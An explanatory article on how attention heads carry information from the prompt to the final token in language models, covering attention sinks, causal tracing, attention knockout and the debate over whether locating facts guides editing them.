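# How attention carries information from the prompt to the final token in language models

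## How the final token depends on earlier tokens

A language model is a neural network that takes a piece of text, called the prompt, and assigns a probability to every token (a word or word fragment) that could come next. Most current language models are transformers, a design from 2017. A transformer splits the prompt into tokens, keeps a separate vector (a list of numbers) for each one, and updates these vectors through a stack of layers. It predicts the next token from the vector of the prompt's last token, called the final token. Information from the earlier tokens can affect the prediction only if it reaches that vector, and attention moves it there.

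### One prompt through the layers

*Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) illustrates factual recall with the prompt "Beats Music is owned by", where the right continuation is "Apple". Real models may split "Beats" in two, but this section treats each word as one token, so the prompt has five tokens and "by" is the final one. The counts below assume a model with 48 layers, like the 1.5-billion-parameter version of GPT-2 that was one of the models in that study.

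The model first looks up a stored vector for each token, its embedding. GPT-2 adds a second vector that encodes the token's position in the sequence. The sum starts the token's residual stream, the running vector at that position, to which every later component adds its output. Each layer has two such components. The attention sublayer computes an update from the vectors of several tokens. The MLP (multilayer perceptron, a small feed-forward network) computes an update from one token's own vector without looking at any other. For token $i$ in layer $\ell$,

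$$x_i^{\ell} = x_i^{\ell-1} + a_i^{\ell} + m_i^{\ell}$$

where $a$ is the attention output and $m$ the MLP output. Real models also rescale the vector before each sublayer, a step that Geva and colleagues leave out of their equations and that the ones here omit too. The state of "by" after layer 48 is therefore a plain sum of its embedding, 48 attention outputs and 48 MLP outputs.

A causal mask lets each token attend only to itself and the tokens before it. In the prompt "Beats Music is owned by", "Beats" attends only to itself, "Music" attends to "Beats" and itself, and only "by" attends to all five tokens. The vector at "Music" therefore cannot depend on the words "is owned by", and it would be the same in every layer if the prompt continued with "was founded in" instead. Any information about ownership that "Music" supplies must be in its vector whether or not the prompt goes on to mention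 ownership.

### What one attention head adds

An attention sublayer has several heads that work in parallel. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) showed that each head can be treated as an independent unit that adds its own vector to the residual stream. This gives the same result as the usual description, which stacks the heads' results and multiplies them by one large matrix.

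Each head has four learned matrices. At the final token $N$, the matrix $W_Q$ turns the vector $x_N$ into a query $q_N$, and $W_K$ turns the vector of each readable token $j$ into a key $k_j$. The dot product of query and key is a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that sum to 1:

$$A(N,j) = \frac{\exp(q_N \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d_h})}{\sum_{m \le N} \exp(q_N \cdot k_m/\sqrt{d_h})}$$

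Here $d_h$ is the number of entries in a query. The other two matrices determine what the head copies. $W_V$ compresses $x_j$ into a shorter value vector and $W_O$ expands the result to the size of the residual stream. Together they form the value-output map, and the head contribution at the final token is

$$h(N) = \sum_{j \le N} A(N,j)\, W_O W_V x_j$$

with each $x_j$ taken as it stands when the layer begins. The sum has one part for each source token. The link from "by" to "Music" in a given layer and head is an attention edge, and to say that "by" reads "Music" means only that the term for "Music" enters this sum.

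The formula separates how much a head takes from a token, $A(N,j)$, from what it takes, $W_O W_V x_j$. Many early studies looked only at the attention weights. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) objected in *Attention is Not Only a Weight* that a large weight on a very short vector contributes almost nothing. Suppose the residual stream has two dimensions, and a head at "by" gives weight 0.8 to "Beats" and 0.2 to "Music", with negligible weight elsewhere.

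| Source token | Weight | After the value-output map | Part of the head contribution | Length of that part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beats | 0.8 | (0.3, −0.4) | (0.24, −0.32) | 0.4 |
| Music | 0.2 | (3, 4) | (0.6, 0.8) | 1.0 |

The head adds (0.84, 0.48) to the residual stream. "Beats" has four times the attention weight of "Music", but its vector is less than half as long. The length still overstates its share of the output, because the vector points partly against the one from "Music". *Contribution Weights* (Cunningham and Cirone, 2026) corrects for direction by projecting each part $c$ onto the total $o$, which gives the share $c \cdot o / \|o\|^2$. By this measure, "Beats" supplies about 5% of the output and "Music" about 95%.

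### Attention sinks

Real models also show lopsided numbers like those for "Beats". In many heads, the first token of the sequence receives most of the weight, whatever the token is. Such a token is called an attention sink. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) reports that in a typical prompt to the 405-billion-parameter Llama model, almost 80% of the attention goes to the first token. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel, 2026) reports a figure of 56% in the smallest GPT-2, measured over layers 4 to 11 for tokens in the second half of 40-token inputs. Zeroing the first word's embedding did not change that figure, but giving the first token the second token's position vector cut it to under 2%. The sink in GPT-2 therefore depends on the position and not on the word. The same study notes that models built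 without these particular parts also develop sinks, so the cause must differ between designs.

A sink passes little information to the tokens that attend to it. *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* (Mudarisov, Burtsev and colleagues, 2026) found in five Gemma, LLaMA and Mistral models that the first token's value vector is 3 to 10 times shorter than a typical one in the same head and points slightly against the others. Many models also place a fixed beginning-of-sequence marker in front of the prompt. Under the causal mask, that marker can attend only to itself, so its vector holds no information about the input (*BOS Summary*, Zhu, Zare Zade and colleagues, 2026). But the sink need not be a special marker, according to *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024). Without a marker, the first token of the example prompt is "Beats", half of the company's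 name. A heavy edge from "by" to "Beats" would then look like a lookup of the company but might not be one.

The sink still affects the output because the attention weights must sum to 1, so weight on the sink reduces the weight left for other tokens. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) shows that if the sink's value is near zero, the head outputs the weighted average of the other tokens' values, multiplied by 1 minus the sink's weight, so a larger sink weight scales the output down. Barbero and colleagues describe a head in Gemma 7B that attends sharply when the previous token is an apostrophe and otherwise puts its weight on the sink, which leaves the residual stream nearly unchanged. Cunningham and Cirone argue that the sink also has an opposing direction that cancels part of the combined contribution of many weakly attended tokens.

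This matters when we remove edges to see what happens. If we delete the edge to "Beats" in the two-token example, the softmax assigns all the weight to "Music". The head then adds (3, 4), which has length 5, about five times the length of the vector it added before (0.97), even though the deleted edge carried almost nothing.

### Reading a vector as a ranking of words

After the last layer, the model multiplies the final token's vector by an unembedding matrix, which yields one score (a logit) for every token in the vocabulary, about 50,000 of them in GPT-2. A softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Since the final vector is a sum and matrix multiplication is linear, each score is also a sum. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) writes out this sum with one term for each head, one for each MLP and one for the embedding.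 A researcher can then calculate how much a given head raised the score of "Apple" relative to that of "Sony", provided the rescaling step stays fixed.

Projection to the vocabulary applies the same matrix earlier, either to an intermediate residual stream state or to the vector that one head adds, and produces a ranking of words. Elhage and colleagues credit the version for intermediate states to Nostalgebraist, a user of the forum LessWrong, who called it the logit lens. Geva and colleagues applied it in layer 40 of GPT-2 to the last token of a subject's name. For "Iron Man", the top words included "Marvel", "Ultron" and "Stark". For Sukarno, the first president of Indonesia, they included "Indonesia" and "Jakarta", but also "Thailand" and "Bangkok".

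The ranking therefore includes associations, some of them wrong, and shouldn't be read as a list of stored facts. Geva and colleagues call the projection an approximation, especially in early layers, where the vectors differ most from the form the unembedding matrix is suited to. The projection can also completely miss information that matters because it changes a later head's query, since a vector carrying such information need not resemble any word. The information that leads to "Apple" may therefore be present at "Music" even if "Apple" ranks low there.

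### What the design settles and what needs a test

Without attention, each token's vector would depend only on that token and its position. MLPs do not change this, because they process each position separately. Elhage and colleagues consider the extreme case of a transformer with no layers, which can at best learn which token tends to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack". If the final token is "by", a model that uses only that token would do better to predict "the" than "Apple".

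If replacing "Beats Music" with "YouTube" changes the prediction to "Google", then the difference passed through attention edges. The architecture guarantees that attention carries information from the prompt to the final token, so no experiment could refute this, and we learn nothing new from an experiment that only confirms it. A small exception is the number of earlier tokens, which GPT-2's position vector supplies without attention.

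The design does not determine which source tokens matter ("Music", "owned", or both), which layers carry out the transfer, or whether "by" attends to the source directly or to another token that attended to it earlier. The vector that arrives could identify the company, carry loose associations, contain the finished answer, or merely favor company names in general. The transfer may not be necessary, since another head or token could supply the same information.

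Evidence about what information a component adds to the final token does not settle whether the prediction depends on that component, or vice versa. Suppose a projection shows "Apple" at the top of what a head adds to the final token. If the probability of "Apple" stays the same after the researcher removes the head, the answer did not depend on that head. Conversely, removing a vector can ruin the prediction even though the vector held only the relation, ownership, and not the answer.

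### Direct and relayed routes

Information can reach the final token by a direct route, where the final token reads the source token, or by a relayed route, where an intermediate token reads the source token and the final token reads the intermediate token in a later layer. For example, "Music" might read "Beats" in layer 5, and "by" might read "Music" in layer 30. *On the Runway Cascade of Transformers for Language Modeling* (Lee and Clark, 2026) draws the same distinction for any pair of tokens and calls the indirect paths between them their runway.

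In a 48-layer model, information can move directly from "Beats" to "by" in any layer, which gives 48 direct paths. A path through "Music" uses two layers, an earlier one in which "Music" attends to "Beats" and a later one in which "by" attends to "Music". The layers must be different because attention in each layer uses the vectors as they stood when the layer began, so there are 48 × 47 / 2 = 1,128 such paths. "Is" and "owned" can also be the intermediate token, which brings the number of paths with one intermediate token to 3,384. Paths with two or three intermediate tokens add another 246,468, for a total of 249,900 paths from the first word of this five-word prompt to the last. If we also distinguish between the $H$ heads in each layer, every direct path splits into $H$ paths and every path with one intermediate token into $H^2$.

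The number of paths doesn't measure how strongly they carry information, and most of them are presumably negligible. Barbero and colleagues derive an upper bound on how much a small change at a source token can change the final state. Up to a constant, the bound is the sum, over all paths, of the product of the attention weights along each path. If "Music" gives weight 0.3 to "Beats" and "by" gives weight 0.2 to "Music", the path from "Beats" through "Music" to "by" contributes 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06. The bound treats the attention weights as fixed, so it leaves out cases where changing the source token changes which tokens a later token attends to.

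Lee and Clark stress, however, that a softmax can give an allowed edge a small weight but never exactly zero, so every intermediate token receives something from every token before it. They add that the final token therefore cannot isolate the source token's contribution. When "by" attends to "Music", it receives a single vector that already includes whatever "Music" received from "Beats".

This makes blocking experiments hard to interpret. In attention knockout, a researcher sets the attention weights of chosen edges to zero and measures how far the probability of the answer falls. Blocking "by" from attending to "Beats" in all 48 layers closes the 48 direct paths but leaves 249,852 others open. If "Apple" remains likely, "Beats" may be irrelevant, or its information may have reached "by" through "Music". If blocking "by" from attending to "Music" makes "Apple" much less likely, the prediction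 depended on information stored at "Music", but that information may have come from "Beats".

Researchers also tend to block attention in a band of layers rather than in all of them. Geva and colleagues used bands of nine layers in GPT-2 and acknowledge that information may have crossed between the two positions in earlier layers. Blocking attention in layers 20 to 28 would not reveal a transfer that was complete by layer 10, no matter how much the answer depended on it.

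## Factual recall in GPT models: restoring states and blocking attention

Researchers who study factual recall intervene on whole states, or on whole groups of attention edges, rather than testing the paths through a model one at a time. They infer the route information takes from whether an intervention restores or damages the model's prediction. Two such experiments on GPT-2, from 2022 and 2023, suggested that the model gathers information about the subject at the last token of the subject's name, and that attention in the upper layers brings what the prediction needs from there to the final token. Later studies have tried to extend or correct this account.

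### Causal tracing

In activation patching, a researcher copies an internal state from one run of a model into another and measures how the output changes. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) used a version they call causal tracing in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. Their main model was GPT-2 XL, the 48-layer version of GPT-2. One of their prompts was "The Space Needle is in downtown", which should be completed with "Seattle".

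The method needs three runs. In the clean run, the model processes the prompt as usual while the researchers store its internal states. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the embeddings of only the subject tokens, here "The Space Needle". The model then has a prompt about something in a downtown area but little information about what it is. In the restored run, they start from the noisy embeddings again, overwrite the vector at one token and one layer with its value from the clean run, and let the model compute everything after that point normally.

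Let $P[o]$ be the probability of the right answer $o$ in the clean run, $P_*[o]$ its probability in the corrupted run, and $P_{*,h}[o]$ its probability after the researchers restore the state $h$. The total effect (TE) and the indirect effect (IE) are

$$\text{TE} = P[o] - P_*[o], \qquad \text{IE}(h) = P_{*,h}[o] - P_*[o]$$

The total effect is how much the noise lowers the probability of the correct answer, and the indirect effect is how much of that probability is recovered by restoring one state. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) gives figures for the similar prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of". The probability of "Seattle" is 0.923 in the clean run and 0.001 in the corrupted run, so the total effect is 0.922. If restoring one state raised the probability to 0.4, the indirect effect of that state would be 0.399, or 43% of the total.

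A restored vector can change the answer only through later layers at its own token and through later tokens that attend to it. A large indirect effect therefore means the vector holds enough of the missing information to shift the prediction, even though the rest of the name is still noisy. The size of the effect doesn't show which attention edges carried the information onward.

### The early site and the late site

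For the main experiment, Meng and colleagues collected 1,000 statements that GPT-2 XL completes correctly. The model gave the right token an average probability of 27.0%. They then added noise with three times the standard deviation of the token embeddings, drawing new noise ten times for each prompt. This cut the average probability to 8.47%, an average total effect of 18.6 percentage points.

Restoring a single vector, the one at the last subject token in layer 15, recovered 8.7 points on average, almost half of the total. (An appendix puts the probability after this restoration at 15.0%, which would make the effect 6.5 points rather than 8.7.) The last subject token is the only part of the name that can attend to the whole name, so it is a natural place for the model to assemble information about the subject. Meng and colleagues call this location the early site.

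They also found a late site, at the final token in the last layers. This didn't surprise them, because restoring the final token's last vector always brings back the clean prediction exactly. It is more informative to find out which sublayers put the answer there.

To separate the effects of the two kinds of sublayer, they restored what an MLP or attention sublayer adds to the residual stream instead of the whole vector. Restoring one sublayer at a time had almost no effect, so they restored the outputs of ten consecutive layers together. At the last subject token, restoring the MLP outputs raised the average probability by up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for the attention outputs. At the final token, the attention outputs had the larger effect. Restoring them in the ten layers centred on layer 32 raised the average probability to 16.5%, 8 points above the corrupted run. Each layer number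 in these results is the middle of a ten-layer band, so a difference of two or three layers means little.

Another test supports the role of the MLPs. Meng and colleagues restored a state at the last subject token as before, but froze the MLP outputs at that token at their corrupted values so the MLPs could not respond to the restored state. States in the lowest layers then lost their effect, while states in higher layers kept most of it. This difference between layers did not appear when they froze the attention outputs instead. The states in the lowest layers seem to identify the subject, and the middle MLPs have to process them before they can help produce "Seattle".

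From these results, Meng and colleagues hypothesized that the middle MLPs recall properties of the subject and add them up at its last token, and that attention in high layers copies the sum to the final token. The evidence for the copying is weaker than the evidence for the MLPs, because restoring an attention output restores the parts from all source tokens at once. The 8 points at the late site show that attention adds useful information to the final token, but not whether that information comes directly from "le", the last piece of "Needle", or from "is" or "in", which could have received it from "le" in an earlier layer.

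### Noise, names and guesses

Causal tracing results depend on the choice of noise. The appendices of *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* report that noise at a third of the usual strength barely hurts the prediction, which leaves little to restore. Uniform noise, and noise with the same mean and covariance as real embeddings, do enough damage for tracing, but the measured effects are smaller. The team also added noise to the token after the subject, to test whether the last subject token stood out merely because it was the last noisy one. The peak stayed at the last subject token. With all of these kinds of noise, the noisy embeddings are unlike any the model was trained on, so it may behave oddly in ways that have nothing to do with recall.

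There are also exceptions to the average pattern. For "Windows Media Player", the decisive state is at "Windows", not "Player". For the headquarters of Mitsubishi Electric, the model relies on "Mitsubishi" and not "Electric", and for the place where Madame de Montesson died, it relies mainly on "Madame". An early token narrows down the answer in these cases. In another case, no part of the name was decisive, and GPT-2 XL seems to have used the word "performing" in the prompt to guess that the person played the piano.

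Correct guesses are a problem for any study that selects prompts by whether the model answers them correctly. A model may complete "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "Sweden" because it has stored the author's birthplace, or because the name sounds Swedish. The study would count both completions as factual recall, although the information that reaches the final token may be quite different.

The layer at which the transfer happens also varies with the task. In an informal set of about 40 prompts for GPT-2 XL, information moved from the noisy token to the final token at about layers 10 to 15 for memorised phrases and at about layer 30 for facts. Among the memorised phrases, the transfer happened at roughly layers 7 to 13 for strings such as ".co.uk" and at layers 15 to 22 for stock English phrases such as "From Wikipedia, the free encyclopedia". In the clearest trace, for ".co.uk", restoring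 the noisy token stops helping in the same layers where restoring the final token starts to help, as expected if the information moves to the final token there.

The figure for facts agrees with the attention peak that Meng and colleagues found at layer 32. The difference may arise because recalling a memorised phrase requires only the identity of the preceding tokens, while recalling a fact requires several layers of MLP processing first. But the prompts about facts also had more tokens between the noisy token and the end, and the model was less confident of its answers to them. Forty prompts are too few to separate these possible causes.

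### How attention knockout works

Geva and colleagues instead studied the transfer by keeping the prompt intact and blocking the attention edges that could carry information from it to the final token.

They did this by extending the causal mask. The mask adds $-\infty$ to the score of every later token before the softmax, and since $e^{-\infty} = 0$, those tokens receive no weight. Attention knockout adds $-\infty$ to the scores of some earlier tokens too, in every head of the chosen layers. If the final token $N$ can no longer attend to a token $b$, the weight on every other token $j$ becomes

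$$A'(N,j) = \frac{A(N,j)}{1 - A(N,b)}$$

because the softmax still produces weights that sum to 1. Suppose a head gives three tokens the weights 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and a researcher blocks the second.

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the block | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| After the block | 0.71 | 0 | 0.29 |

The two remaining tokens each gain 43%. A knockout therefore removes what the head took from the blocked token and amplifies what it takes from the others. If the prediction gets worse, either change could be the reason. A researcher could avoid the amplification by setting the second token's value vector to zero, which would leave the other weights at 0.5 and 0.2. Geva and colleagues mention such a method from another group and regard its blocking effect as the same. Both methods do block the same edge, but the rest of the head's output differs between them.

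Blocking attention in one layer also affects later layers. A block in layer 20 changes the final token's vector, which changes its queries in layer 21, so the token may distribute its attention differently even over unblocked edges.

Researchers still usually block attention by masking it before the softmax. *Back to the Question* (2026) does this in layers 9 to 17 of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that takes images and text, and likewise leaves the parameters and all other connections unchanged.

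### Blocking the subject and the relation

Geva and colleagues took queries from CounterFact, Meng and colleagues' collection of factual prompts, and kept those that each model answered correctly. This left 1,209 queries for GPT-2 XL and 1,199 for GPT-J, a 2021 model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers. They divided the tokens before the final one into subject tokens and all others, which they treated as expressing the relation. In "Beats Music is owned by", the subject tokens are "Beats" and "Music", and the others are "is" and "owned".

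For each layer, Geva and colleagues blocked the final token from attending to either the subject tokens or the other tokens, in a window of nine layers around that layer in GPT-2 and five in GPT-J. They measured the relative change in the probability of the answer. Blocking the subject tokens in the middle-upper layers reduced that probability by up to 60%. The largest reduction from blocking the other tokens was 35% to 45%, and it came in earlier layers. Geva and colleagues conclude that information about the relation reaches the final token before information about the subject. Blocking attention alone can't show what information the final token takes from the subject tokens in the middle-upper layers.

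In causal tracing experiments by Meng and colleagues, adding noise to the whole subject lowered the average probability of the answer from 27.0% to 8.47%, a relative loss of 69%. Blocking attention from the final token to the subject in only nine of the 48 layers caused nearly as large a relative loss. The comparison is rough because the samples and the averaging differ, but it suggests that this direct route carries a large share of what the subject contributes.

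Geva and colleagues also tested which subject token the final token depends on. They blocked the edges to all subject tokens in GPT-2 except one. When they left only the first or only the second-to-last subject token open, the prediction's probability typically fell by 50% to 100%. When they left only the last one open, the model usually still made the same prediction. This agrees with the early site in causal tracing. It also shows, as tracing could not, that the final token reads this position directly and can usually do without direct access to the rest of the name.

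The two studies agree, but they are not fully independent. Geva and colleagues took their prompts from the same dataset, CounterFact, selected them by the same procedure, and used the same version of GPT-2. If something about CounterFact favours the last subject token, such as its short prompts or many personal names, that bias would affect both studies.

### The first position

In GPT-2, the first token of the prompt is usually an attention sink, and many CounterFact prompts begin with the subject. In those prompts, blocking attention to the subject also blocks attention to the sink. Geva and colleagues noticed that blocking attention to the first position substantially hurts the prediction, whichever token is there.

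The renormalisation may explain this. Suppose a head at the final token gives 0.8 of its weight to the first token, 0.05 to the last subject token and 0.15 to everything else. Blocking only the last subject token raises the weight on everything else from 0.15 to 0.16. Blocking the first token as well raises it to 1, more than six times its original value. That increase may make the answer worse even if the subject supplied no information.

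The size of this problem probably depends on the layer. *Attention Sinks and Outliers in Attention Residuals* (2026) reports that in LLaMA-3.2-1B the attention weight on the first token grows with depth. If GPT-2 behaves similarly, the distortion would be worse in the upper layers, where the subject effect also peaks.

Geva and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment without blocking attention to the first position. The peaks stayed in the same places but shrank. Blocking the subject now reduced the probability by up to 40% instead of 60%. Blocking the other tokens in layers 5 to 20 of GPT-J reduced it by less than 5%, compared with about 20% before. The main result for the subject therefore holds, but most of the broad early effect of the relation tokens in GPT-J outside the peak disappears.

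The lower figure isn't a clean measure of the subject's contribution either. When the prompt begins with the subject, as with "Windows Media Player", leaving the first position open means the final token can still get information from "Windows". The gap between 60% and 40% may therefore come partly from damage caused by the missing sink and partly from this remaining information, and the control can't separate the two.

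As another check, Geva and colleagues separated prompts that begin with the subject from those where it comes later, as in "The headquarter of WWE is in". The effect of blocking the subject appeared in the same range of layers in both groups. When the subject came later, blocking the other tokens did more damage and affected more layers. The researchers attribute this to the first position, which holds a relation token in these prompts.

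*Deneb-Vritra* (2026), which uses knockouts on prompts that list several options with names and descriptions, argues for a more general safeguard. Because a knockout changes the computation and not the input, the study also blocks other kinds of edges in the same layers. If blocking any of them hurts equally, the damage is little evidence about the edge in question. The experiment with GPT-2 and GPT-J has a partial control of this kind, since the damage from blocking the subject and the damage from blocking the other tokens peak in different layers. General damage from masking would not obviously produce two separate peaks. However, the groups differ in how many tokens they contain and how much attention they normally receive, so blocking one redistributes more attention weight than blocking the other.

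### Windows and leaks

The width of the window affects what a knockout can detect. Geva and colleagues tried windows of 1, 5, 9, 13, 17 and 21 layers. Wider windows produced larger losses, and in most of the results, blocking the relation took effect at earlier layers than blocking the subject. The exception was the single-layer window in GPT-2, where blocking the relation tokens made no significant difference. They suggest that the model processes the relation over several layers, so no single layer is essential.

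That explanation fits Meng and colleagues' finding that restoring the output of a single sublayer had almost no effect. But it also means that the edges from the relation tokens are critical only as a group. If information from "owned" can reach the final token in layer 8 or in layer 9, blocking layer 8 alone does nothing, even though layer 8 may still play a part in a normal run. Blocking a wide window of layers avoids this problem but locates the transfer less exactly. It also disturbs more of the network, so a large loss is less specific evidence. Geva and colleagues expect larger losses from wider windows because the model can no longer combine the parts of the prompt properly.

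When attention between two tokens is blocked at some layers, information can still leak between them at lower layers. Geva and colleagues give two replies to this problem. They blocked a range of layers, which makes leaks less likely, and they looked for critical edges, which remain critical even if some information passes elsewhere.

The second reply works only when a block has a large effect. If the probability of "Apple" falls sharply when attention from "by" to "Music" is blocked in the upper layers, the information transferred earlier was not enough. Blocking the relation tokens in the upper layers of GPT-2 could be harmless because the transfer is already complete, which is how Geva and colleagues interpret the order of the two peaks, or because the same information is available from another token by then.

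Indirect routes create a different problem, since "owned" can attend to "Music" in one layer and "by" can attend to "owned" in a later one. Blocking the edges from "by" to "is" and "owned" therefore blocks information about the relation together with any information about the subject that those tokens have picked up, so the loss of 35% to 45% may not all be due to the relation. Prompts with the subject near the end would help, because the words before the subject can't contain information about it, but in these prompts the attention sink is one of the relation tokens.

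Besides the knockouts, Geva and colleagues used a measure that doesn't alter the computation. For each token and layer, they multiplied the vector by the gradient of the answer's score to estimate how much that vector contributes to the score. On average over the dataset, the subject tokens stayed relevant until about two thirds of the way through the layers, while the other tokens mattered mainly in the first few. This matches the order of the two peaks, and renormalisation can't have produced it. It is hard to judge how much weight this result deserves, because gradient measures don't always agree with interventions. When Meng and colleagues tried integrated gradients, another gradient method, their maps were scattered, and neither the last subject token nor the middle MLPs stood out.

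### Where information is and where it moves

Geva and colleagues say that causal tracing tests where information is located, while their method, knockout, tests where it propagates. The results can differ because attention copies information without removing it from the source. When attention at "by" copies information from "Music" in layer 30, the vector at "Music" doesn't change, and it may still hold that information in layer 40, when it is no longer used. The information may also be available at "Music" in layer 15, many layers before attention copies it to "by".

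GPT-2 XL seems to show such a delay. The early site peaks at layer 15 (layer 17 for the MLP outputs), while the attention outputs at the final token peak at layer 32 and the subject knockout does its damage in the middle-upper layers. Taking the early site as the location of the transfer would put it about 15 layers too low.

A positive result in tracing shows that restoring a state is enough to repair a damaged run, given everything else in that run, while a positive result in knockout shows that an intact run needs the blocked edge. If two tokens each hold a full copy of the information about the subject, and the final token reads both, restoring either copy brings the answer back, so tracing marks both tokens. Blocking either one has no effect because the other copy remains, so knockout marks neither. If the prediction instead needs a different piece of information from each token, restoring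 one token when both are damaged achieves little, but blocking either one in an intact run ruins the answer.

The subject and the relation resemble the case with two necessary pieces, since "Apple" follows from neither "Beats Music" nor "owned by" alone. Meng and colleagues' causal tracing could hardly have revealed this, because they mostly put noise only on the subject. In those runs the relation tokens kept their own information, so there was none to restore. Geva and colleagues found the relation's role by blocking attention edges in a clean run, which also showed that its information reaches the final token before the subject's.

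### Does knowing the location help with editing?

If a model stores a fact in certain layers, one would expect changes to those layers to be the best way to change the fact. Meng and colleagues relied on this expectation when they tested their account by editing weights. They treated the second matrix $W$ of an MLP as a memory that turns a key into a value. The key $k_*$ is the activation inside the MLP at the last subject token, averaged over several contexts, and the value is what the MLP adds to the residual stream in response. Their method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), searches for a value $v_*$ that makes the model give a chosen false answer, and then sets

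$$\hat{W} = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - W k_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_*}$$

The matrix $C$, estimated from Wikipedia text, describes how keys are usually distributed and keeps the edit's effect on other keys small. Multiplying $\hat{W}$ by $k_*$ cancels the denominator and leaves exactly $v_*$. After an edit that moves the Eiffel Tower to Rome, the model also places the tower across from St. Peter's Basilica, which suggests that the change goes beyond one memorised sentence.

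For comparison, Meng and colleagues fine-tuned the query, key and value matrices of all heads in layer 33, near the attention peak at the final token. The edited model reproduced the false statement when given the original prompt, but when asked "What is the Eiffel Tower?" it described a symbol of France. They take the contrast as support for their view that MLPs recall the fact and late attention reads it out as a particular sequence of words.

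Hase and colleagues showed that this kind of support is much weaker than it seems. For each of 652 facts that GPT-J completes correctly, they compared the causal tracing effect at a layer with how well an edit at that layer worked. They scored each edit by the rise in the probability of the new false answer, divided by the largest possible rise. ROME usually edits layer 6 of GPT-J because tracing effects are high in that region on average. But the traces for individual facts often peaked elsewhere, for example in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20.

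Hase and colleagues found that the tracing effect at a layer does little to predict how well an edit at that layer works. The correlation between the two was −0.13 at layer 6 and near zero at most other layers, whereas it should be positive if facts are best edited where tracing locates them. In a regression over all the layers they tested, the choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success. The tracing effect alone explained 1.6%, and adding it to the choice of layer raised the total only to 94.8%.

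These numbers leave some room for doubt because ROME succeeded almost everywhere, with an average score of 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other tested layer except the last. Most of the variance that the choice of layer explains is thus presumably the difference between the last layer and the rest, and there isn't much left for tracing to predict among edits that nearly always work. But Hase and colleagues also tried fine-tuning and several other editing tasks, such as erasing or strengthening a fact, where the choice of layer explained less. Tracing still explained at most another 3.2% of the variance. It did best in a task called Fact Forcing, in which the edited model has to give the true answer to a prompt with a noisy subject, the same input that causal tracing uses.

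Their explanation is that an edit in one layer can override what other layers contribute, because every layer adds to the same residual stream. An edit at layer 6 may determine the answer even if the fact is stored in layers 16 to 20. They call this a hypothesis and admit that it is surprising, since later layers depend on receiving the right input from earlier ones.

Hase and colleagues argue that finding where a model carries a fact and finding the best place to change it are different tasks, so success in one is no evidence for the other. They don't conclude that causal tracing is wrong about where representations carry information. But the argument weakens the case that Meng and colleagues made for their account, because a successful edit to an MLP does not confirm that the fact was there, and the poor result of editing attention in layer 33 does not show that attention only reads facts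 out. Geva and colleagues cite the same discrepancy as a reason to study how a model retrieves a fact during a run, and not only where it keeps it. The objection doesn't apply to their knockouts, which don't depend on any claim about editing.

Hase and colleagues used short English prompts and models of at most 6 billion parameters, and they warn that other kinds of knowledge or larger models could behave differently. Later work has produced mixed results. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) found that tracing can give different layers for the same fact when the wording changes. It traced the Eiffel Tower's location to layer 16 for "is in the middle of", layer 12 for "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of", and layer 20 for a third phrasing. For the Space Needle's location, a change in wording shifted the result from layer 18 to layer 14. These few examples are not a systematic sample, but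 they make it hard to pick a single layer to edit based on one trace.

*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) repeated the comparison in models that fill in masked tokens instead of always predicting the next one. In LLaDA, the correlation between tracing effect and editing success across layers was 0.98. In Dream, it was only 0.33, because edits kept working in layers where the tracing effect had declined. These correlations are across layers, whereas the −0.13 in GPT-J is across facts at the same layer. Tracing could therefore identify a good range of layers to edit on average, as in LLaDA, and still be useless for choosing the layer for a particular fact.

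## What attention heads deliver in factual recall

Attention knockout did not show what information moves from the last subject token to the final token. In the prompt "Beats Music is owned by", the heads at "by" might add the answer itself, "Apple". They might instead add only the identity of the company, which the MLPs at "by" then use to look up its owner. Or several heads might each add something that only partly favours "Apple", with their sum making it the top prediction. Researchers argued for each of these accounts in 2023 and 2024, mostly using models that are small by current standards.

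### How the subject's vector gains information

Geva and colleagues describe recall in three steps. First, MLPs at the last subject token add many associations to its vector, a process they call enrichment. Information about the relation then reaches the final token. Finally, heads at the final token read the enriched vector and extract the one attribute that matches the relation, here "Apple".

To test the first step, they measured how much information about a subject its vector contains. For each subject, they retrieved 100 Wikipedia paragraphs, kept those that contained its exact name, and listed the tokens in them, leaving out common words and very short fragments. The lists for GPT-2 averaged 1,154 tokens. They then projected the subject's vector to the vocabulary and took the 50 highest-ranked tokens. The attributes rate is the share of these 50 tokens that appear on the subject's list,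 so 20 matches would give a rate of 40%.

At the last subject token, the rate climbed through the layers to almost 50%. The average of the subject's raw token embeddings scored only 4.1% in GPT-2, so most of the associations must come from later processing. For the ice hockey player Mark Messier, the top tokens included "Jr", "Sr" and "era" at layer 25, and "Hockey", "NHL" and "Rangers" by layer 35.

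Geva and colleagues then zeroed the output of either the MLPs or the attention sublayers at this token in ten consecutive layers. Zeroing the early MLPs cut the attributes rate at layer 40 by about 88% on average, while zeroing attention cut it by less than 30%. MLPs therefore supply most of what the measure detects. But the measure is loose, because it counts any token that appears in the same paragraphs as the subject, whether or not that token describes the subject accurately. Some of the 88% drop may also be general damage, since the later layers never received vectors missing ten MLP outputs during training.

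### Extraction events

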